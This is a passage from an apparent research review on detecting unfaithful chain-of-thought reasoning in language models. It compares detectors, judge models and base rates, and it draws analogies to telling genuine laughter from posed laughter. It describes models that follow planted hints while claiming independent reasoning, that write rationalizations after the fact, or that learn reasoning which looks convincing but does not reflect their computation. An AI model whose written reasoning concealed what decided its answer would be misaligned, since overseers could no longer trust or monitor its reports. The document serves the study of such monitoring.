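| Questions | Qwen judge | Qwen probe | Qwen VERITAS | Llama judge | Llama probe | Llama VERITAS |
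|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 67.3% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 53.6% | 67.7% | 72.0% |
| LogiQA | 60.6% | 56.1% | 71.9% | 59.1% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 57.1% | 72.6% | 76.8% | 47.8% | 70.9% | 77.3% |
| HLE-Bio | 44.4% | 54.5% | 64.1% | 47.9% | 55.8% | 62.1% |

VERITAS scored highest in every row, but sometimes by a small margin. On the logic questions, answer tracing with Qwen3-4B reached 70.9%, one point less than VERITAS. Wang and colleagues report whichever version of VERITAS had the highest balanced accuracy, which tends to overstate how well it would do on new data.

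The judges were small, and several of their scores are at or below chance. GPT-4o-mini, which isn't a large model either, had a pooled AUROC of 0.782 on nearly the same chains, while VERITAS with Qwen3-4B averaged 0.765 over the four sets. Pooled and averaged figures aren't strictly comparable, but these give no reason to think that VERITAS beats a better judge.

VERITAS may also score well partly by recognizing wrong answers. Flagging every wrong answer gives a balanced accuracy of about 70% on the whole benchmark, close to the 72% that VERITAS averages with Qwen3-4B. Wang and colleagues don't report results for right and wrong answers separately, so we can't tell how much this contributes to its score.

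Qwen3-4B wrote none of the reasoning chains in this experiment, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote only about a quarter of them, so the activations mostly show how one model represents another model's text. Since the question and the text determine those activations, VERITAS can't distinguish a recalled answer from a worked-out one if the text is the same. The VERITAS paper describes the method as a way to see how reasoning goes wrong inside a model, but here it was closer to a way of judging text than to a record of the computation that produced it.

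Wang and colleagues also tested VERITAS on BonaFide, a set of 1,016 chains from ten models. In every chain, the model had followed a misleading hint. VERITAS reached a balanced accuracy of 85% with Qwen3-4B and 88% with Llama. The chains are labelled by whether the text states that the model relied on the hint, so a detector can succeed by recognizing such a statement, without detecting whether the steps affected the answer.

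VERITAS kept 88% to 90% of its balanced accuracy when trained on one part of *FaithCoT-Bench* and tested unchanged on another. But guessing already gives 50%, so a fall from 72% to about 64% removes roughly a third of its advantage over guessing.

### When the data or the random seed changes

A detector should classify a chain of reasoning the same way after someone translates or rewords it. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether detectors do this, covering 14,996 chains, eight model families and ten kinds of change. Some changes, such as paraphrasing, should leave the label the same, while others should reverse it.

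All the existing detectors lost at least 0.15 AUROC when tested on new subjects, models or languages. One fell from 0.77 to 0.48, about chance, when the language changed. Detectors trained on one model and tested on another in the same family had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.66. Those trained on open models and tested on closed ones had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.60.

Over 80% of the inconsistency in verdicts came from differences between random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that set the random choices in a run. A verdict may therefore depend more on chance than on the chain's wording or language. Mohammad and colleagues had expected changes in wording or language to cause most of the inconsistency.

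Their own detector, SIFT, measures how activations change between layers and between steps, how stable the model's attention is, and whether the final answer is readable in the first half of the chain. They trained it to work under several conditions at once and let it abstain when a chain looked unfamiliar. It made 64% fewer inconsistent judgments than the best earlier single-seed detector.

A much simpler remedy did almost as well. Mohammad and colleagues scored detectors with

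score = coverage × 2(1 − V)A / ((1 − V) + A)

where V is how often a verdict changes when it shouldn't, A is how often it changes correctly when it should, and coverage is the share of chains that get a verdict. SIFT scored 0.72, and combining four runs of another detector with different seeds scored 0.71. When both gave verdicts on 70% of chains, the scores were 0.64 and 0.62, a difference well within chance.

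SIFT had to abstain on 51% of chains to meet its target error rate. By the formula, a detector's score can't exceed its coverage, which would be 0.49 here, so the 0.72 score must come from a setting with fewer abstentions. That setting doesn't guarantee the target error rate.

They also prove a limit on tests that change the text or the question and record the answer. If a model that uses its written steps and one that doesn't would respond identically to every available test, no detector built on those tests can distinguish them. Internal states may supply the missing information, but training a detector on them still requires trustworthy labels.

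### What judge models miss

Judges have done well against human labels, but those labels are uncertain. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested judges on planted errors whose locations were known. The errors were added to 450 math solutions in which people had approved every step. In each solution, a language model rewrote one step so that it still sounded plausible but no longer followed from the text before it. This tests whether a judge can follow an argument, not whether it can tell if the argument produced the answer.

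The judges saw either one step with everything before it or the whole solution, in which they had to find the error. Mittal and Arike also gave the judges the original solutions to measure false alarms.

| Judge | One step: errors caught | One step: false alarms | Whole solution: errors caught | Whole solution: false alarms | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
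| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most errors in single steps, but it also raised nearly three times as many false alarms as the others. When given whole solutions, every judge reported an error in at least 40% of the correct ones. A longer text gives a judge more chances to object, and asking where the error is may suggest that there is one. For o4-mini, balanced accuracy fell from about 91% on single steps to 77% on whole solutions.

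Mittal and Arike also deleted steps from the middle of each solution and asked the judges to rate how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps gone, the judges still gave average scores between 2.9 and 3.3. The reference score was 2.2, though it came from GPT-4.1, which had seen the full solution and the deleted steps, and not from human raters. Still, judges seem to overlook gaps when the remaining text reads smoothly, which matters because skipped steps were the experts' most common reason for calling a chain unfaithful.

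All three judges date from 2025 and had only one prompt for each task. Newer models or better prompts might do better.

### How often a flag is right

As with faked pain, false alarms can outnumber correct flags when the thing to be detected is rare. Suppose a detector classifies 75% of unfaithful chains and 75% of faithful chains correctly, which is about the level VERITAS reached on its better sets. The share of its flags that are right depends on how common unfaithful chains are:

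share of flags that are right = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of chains that are unfaithful, s is the share of unfaithful chains that the detector flags, and f is the share of faithful chains that it flags. The table shows the calculation for 2,000 chains.

| Unfaithful chains | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 (26%) | 390 | 370 | 51% |
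| 100 (5%) | 75 | 475 | 14% |

When 26% of the chains are unfaithful, as in the benchmark release, about half of the detector's flags are right. When 5% are unfaithful, only about one in seven is right. In BonaFide, where 87.5% of the chains are unfaithful, about 95% of the same detector's flags would be right. The detector is equally good in all three cases, so a high success rate on a set of mostly unfaithful chains is weak evidence of how often its flags would be right in ordinary use.

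If 5% of chains are unfaithful, then for half of its flags to be correct, the detector would have to mistakenly flag only about 4% of faithful chains instead of 25%. Even at 25%, it could help an auditor decide what to examine first. Reviewing the 550 chains it flags would uncover 75 of the 100 unfaithful ones, while reviewing 550 at random would uncover about 28.

### What each detector needs

Many people who might want to use a detector don't have the access it requires.

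| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Judge model | The full reasoning text |
| VERITAS | The full text and the weights of some open model to run it through |
| Editing tests | The full text and a way to make the same model continue from an altered version |
| Answer tracing and information gain | The full text and the probabilities the model gives to particular words |
| Simple probes and SIFT | The full text and the model's activations, which usually means having its weights |

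This is why the benchmark has no scores for probability-based methods on closed models. Outsiders can't properly use a judge on many closed models either, because they receive only a summary of the reasoning. A judge can flag a flaw in the summary, but that doesn't show whether the flaw was in the original text.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends that developers give qualified outsiders the raw reasoning text and relevant details of how their models work. Developers have reason to hesitate, because competitors could train their own models on the text and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. But limited access is possible. In a pilot assessment, several developers shared internal models and their raw chains of thought with METR.

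For now, outsiders depend mostly on what developers choose to publish. Davies and Bearman compared OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none reports a full set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some results, but they measure faithfulness differently. OpenAI also reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models, and that the model could do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Detectors that need a chain of thought can't be used when the model does tasks this way.

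## Which lessons from people apply to language models

Most of the warnings from research on laughter and smiles also apply to language models. Observers trust cues that carry little information, a detector trained on labels based on opinion learns those opinions, displays made on request can differ from natural ones, and people can fake the signs that others trust. There is much less reason to hope for a reliable outward sign in language models, because a model has no separate system for producing performed text.

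Nobody appears to have published a comparison of written reasoning with laughter or smiles. The blog post *speak your truth* (2025) comes close. It compares testing faithfulness to telling whether someone is lying, where we can't look into the person's brain, so we rely on signs such as fidgeting. Barez and colleagues compare unfaithful reasoning to confabulation, in which people sincerely give false explanations of their own choices. They also mention patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated. In these patients, the hemisphere that controls language makes up reasons for actions that the other hemisphere started.

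A chain of thought that leaves out a hint is more like confabulation than like laughter or a smile, because confabulation is also a verbal account that can be false. Laughter and smiles are more useful for thinking about detection, because experimenters often know how each display came about and have measured how well observers tell genuine displays from performed ones.

### Cues that convince and cues that discriminate

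Listeners in 21 societies judged laughs by features that identified the true category only 64% of the time, although the recordings seemed to contain better evidence. People who read a model's reasoning may do even worse. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 people 50 questions about how DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had solved grade-school math problems. Each question showed a target sentence from the reasoning and four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the earlier sentence whose deletion made the model write something different in place of the target. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, and people who took longer did no better.

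In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," but many readers would choose the earlier sentence that repeats the figures from the problem.

This test probably underrates readers. The 60 is also in the problem, so the model can still state it after researchers delete the sentence that repeats it, just as it can recompute a deleted hypotenuse. The line about breaking the problem down affected what the model wrote next, but the 60 can't have come from that line. A participant who chose the sentence with the figures may have had a reasonable idea of what the model was using.

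Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested judge models instead of people and measured importance without deleting anything. They had a model continue 50 times from each point in its chain and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step's *advantage* is the change in that probability:

advantage = P(original answer | text up to and including the step) − P(original answer | text before the step)

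In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, and the two sentences look equally important. The probability didn't change the first time, but the second time the model found a wrong sign in the position of a point, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In chains from Qwen3-1.7B, only 1.8% of steps qualified. Large enough judge models that saw only the text could find these steps a little better than chance. Models trained on the measurements did much better, but mainly on chains that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong-answer chains and 8% to 16% in right-answer chains. Even with the noise in the labels, an ideal predictor would reach roughly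 61% and 72%, respectively. Consequential steps may be easier to find in wrong-answer chains because the decisive step is often just the sentence that states the answer.

Advantage can also miss a step that the model needs, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. If a model always works out the 13 before it adds up the sides of the triangle, writing 13 doesn't change its chance of answering 30, even if it needs the 13 on the page. A judge that picked this step as important would be marked wrong.

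The lesson from laughter still applies, since what looks important to a reader is a poor guide to what changes the model's output on either measure. But there is less reason to expect the text to contain better cues. For chains with right answers, even models trained on thousands of measured steps detected little.

### Labels made from opinions

A classifier trained on most people's judgment of whether a laugh is real learns to predict that judgment, even when it is wrong. The labels in *FaithCoT-Bench* carry the same risk, because two experts assigned them by reading the chains of thought.

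In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence on 25 of the 50 questions. Chance would produce far less agreement, but the popular choice was right on only 40% of those 25 questions. A detector trained on the majority's choices would learn more wrong answers than right ones, and it could still score close to 100% when tested against those choices. Experts may do better, though neither a science background nor familiarity with reasoning text made a difference among these participants.

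This warning matters more for models than for laughter. A researcher who doubts listeners' judgments of a laugh can often check how it was recorded, but there is usually nothing comparable to check for a chain of thought.

### Examples made on request

Posed smiles were bigger than spontaneous ones in some experiments and smaller in another, apparently depending on how researchers got people to pose. Zloteanu and Krumhuber found that observers' judgments also change with the method. They criticize the usual design of comparing one kind of genuine display with one kind of deliberate display.

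Detectors of performed reasoning have had the same problem. Probes trained on planted hints or on rationalizations that models were instructed to write transferred weakly or not at all to chains of thought that experts had labelled.

An experiment by Du and colleagues suggests that a planted hint can make a model's written reasoning matter less to its answer. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which, by broad agreement, the writer had behaved badly. With a hint, the model sided with the writer 95% of the time, up from 37%, and the share of chains with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. The hint usually settled the answer before the model started reasoning, so training a detector on hinted chains would expose it mostly to this extreme form of performed reasoning. Performed reasoning that arises without a hint may be less extreme. For example, in many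 of the contradictory answers that Arcuschin and colleagues collected without planting anything, the model may have used the steps it wrote but started from altered facts.

This lesson therefore applies to language models, as does the remedy of testing on several kinds of example. The drawback in both fields is that the examples that matter most, laughs from real conversations and reasoning chains from ordinary use, have the least certain labels.

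### Signs that a model can copy

Most students in one experiment could copy a Duchenne smile from a photograph, although psychologists had long trusted it as a sign of enjoyment. Similarly, if developers reward a model for how good its reasoning looks, it can learn to write convincing reasoning that has little to do with what it does.

A model can also pick up such signs without being rewarded for them. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model whose reasoning includes apparent frustration ("brain fart"), guesswork ("wing it") and self-praise ("nailed it"). The paper suggests that the model learned these phrases from internet forums and other informal writing in its training data.

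Copying is more basic in models than in people. Babies smile long before anyone can ask them to pose, but a language model first learns to write "wait" by predicting text in which people wrote it. Any connection with the model's own uncertainty has to develop on top of this copying. Some connection seems to exist, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote about half as many turning points when a probe's confidence in the model's answer was high from start to finish. That makes "wait" weak evidence of real reconsideration, and researchers would have to check the connection again for each new model.

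### One network instead of two pathways

Miele and colleagues describe partly separate pathways for spontaneous and voluntary smiles, so researchers have a reason to look for an outward difference between the two kinds of smile.

A language model writes all its text with one network and has no second system with different physical limits. A sentence that reports a real calculation is no harder for it to produce than the same sentence written for show. Performed reasoning therefore need not have any fixed outward sign.

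A single network can contain many routes to an answer, but unlike the pathways for smiling, which divide roughly into real and performed, they don't divide into one for real reasoning and another for performance. Claude 3.5 Haiku used parallel paths to add 36 and 59, and Barez and colleagues suggest that a model asked for the square root of 144 might recall the answer, calculate it and match the question to similar ones all at once. These routes also differ from problem to problem.

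Performed reasoning can still have typical features, such as fewer turning points, but these are tendencies of particular models on particular tasks and may not last. The models that Young tested differed widely in how often they disclosed hints, and existing detectors did worse when the model or language changed.

A model might also use words in a sense no reader would guess, as Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) point out in *State over Tokens*. They imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...) by writing down each number and using the list to compute the next. It would work equally well if it added 10 to every number before writing it and subtracted 10 when reading it back. An observer would see 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and think the numbers were wrong, although the program needed all of them. A phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could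 likewise stand for something else inside a model.

This argument shows only what is possible. In the paraphrasing test by Lanham's team, the model seemed to rely on the ordinary meaning of its words. The lack of a second pathway is the stronger reason to doubt that anyone will find a Duchenne marker for reasoning.

### Running the same model again

Researchers can restart a language model from the same question and the same half-finished text, change one sentence or one set of activations, and compare the results over many runs. Psychologists can't do this with people. For example, they can't return someone to the moment before a laugh and take away the joke to see whether the person still laughs.

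Researchers can test a model's reasoning directly by deleting or inserting steps and rerunning the model. This partly makes up for the biggest disadvantage of studying models, which is that nobody knows how a given chain of reasoning came about. It also lets them rely less on outward cues than researchers who study laughter, who have no such direct test. The test is imperfect because the altered run differs from the original, and the model may recover a deleted step or ignore an inserted one.

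Developers can try to change how much a model's written reasoning affects its answers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes training that penalizes a model if its answers stay the same when someone alters its reasoning. This may make the written steps affect the answer more without making them a faithful account of how the model reached it. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, found that influence and faithfulness don't always go together. Such training might also discourage a model from noticing and correcting mistakes in its own reasoning text.

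### One label for hundreds of steps

Experimenters label a whole laugh as posed based on how they obtained it. But a single label for a chain of thought can be seriously misleading, because the chain may contain hundreds of steps, only some of which the model uses.

The number of chains that count as performed depends heavily on the rule. If one decorative step were enough, nearly every long chain would count. A stricter rule would count a chain only if it had no consequential step. Du and colleagues found at least one consequential step in nearly all chains on the AIME math competition when the models' extended reasoning mode was turned off, so almost none of those chains would count under the stricter rule. Chains on easier problems had a consequential step less often.

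Yes-or-no labels like those used for laughs are therefore a poor fit for a model's reasoning. It makes more sense to ask which steps affected the answer, as Zhao and colleagues do by scoring each step separately.

### What laughter and reasoning text are for

Many people who study laughter would object to treating a posed display as an imitation of a real one, as the comparison has done so far. Bryant says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Ability to Identify Genuine Laughter Transcends Culture* that "technically, all laughs are real" and that different vocal systems produce them. A laughter researcher writes in The Conversation's *Laughter can communicate a lot more than good humor* that there is no such thing as a fake laugh, because all laughter serves some social purpose, such as showing friendliness or putting someone down. *Social Context Disambiguates the Interpretation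 of Laughter* adds that laughter helps people take turns in conversation by signalling that a speaker may be about to finish.

Zloteanu and Krumhuber describe two views of facial expressions. On one view, an expression is a cue that unintentionally reveals a feeling, so observers should ask whether the person has that feeling. On the other, it is a signal that people use to influence each other, and a deliberate smile can do this as well as a spontaneous one. Neither view covers every case, since people blush even when they don't want to.

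Reasoning text might also be useful as communication even when it didn't produce the answer. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) points out that such text sounds like something a tutor might say. A tutor who already knows that the perimeter is 30 cm still writes out the steps so that a student can follow them, and nobody would call this deceptive. Barez and colleagues describe a similar defence from some researchers. A model might copy a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data, then justify it from textbook knowledge. The justification would be unfaithful, but a doctor could use it to check the diagnosis.

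Barez and colleagues regard unfaithful explanation as a failure. They argue that if replacing a statement in the reasoning with its opposite doesn't change the model's answer, the statement is irrelevant and shouldn't be there. The tutor's steps would fail this test. Barez and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, then reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the report would try to fix the wrong fault.

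These positions differ less than they seem to, because Barez and colleagues also recommend that people keep using chains of thought to communicate. How useful a chain of thought is depends on what the reader wants to know. The tutor's steps can show that 30 is right for this triangle, but if the model recalled the number, they don't show whether it could solve an unfamiliar one.

In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that people's explanations also leave out influences, and asks why we should expect more of models. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants explanations to list every influence, but it is less convincing when the omitted influence decided the answer, as a professor's suggestion sometimes does.

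Boppana and colleagues explain performed reasoning without treating it as dishonest. They ask which of the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation a model has reason to follow when training mainly rewards correct answers.

| Grice's rule | What a cooperative speaker does | Does rewarding correct answers encourage it? |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Says only what the evidence supports | Usually |
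| Relation | Stays relevant | Usually |
| Quantity | Says as much as the listener needs, and no more | No |
| Manner | Speaks clearly | No |

This predicts text that stays on topic and is rarely blatantly false, but goes on too long and reveals the answer late. DeepSeek-R1's three passes through the options for "New World Order" fit this description well. A judge model reading such text behaves like a cooperative listener, and it makes mistakes when it treats the speaker as cooperative too.

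Boppana and colleagues admit that their account explains less about rationalization after the fact. The rule of quality may explain why. Training on correct answers tends to discourage false statements about the problem, because these lead to wrong answers, but it does much less to discourage false statements about the model itself. If a model follows the professor and writes that it reached B independently, this training doesn't penalize the false statement. For this kind of text, Barez and colleagues' view seems right, because the reader gets a false belief about why the model chose B.

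The comparison with polite laughter also assumes an audience, and a chain of thought may not have one. Levy and colleagues compare a model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The notes only have to be useful to their writer, and an onlooker could easily misread them. METR expects a chain of thought to be most informative when the model needs it for the behavior in question.

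Polite laughter is a closer match for the final response, which developers do train with readers in mind. When the reasoning credits a hint that the response leaves out, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) allows that the model may be polishing its answer rather than hiding the hint. Asking the model what influenced it would help only a little, because admitting the hint's influence would fit the polishing explanation, but a denial could be another mistaken account of its own processing.
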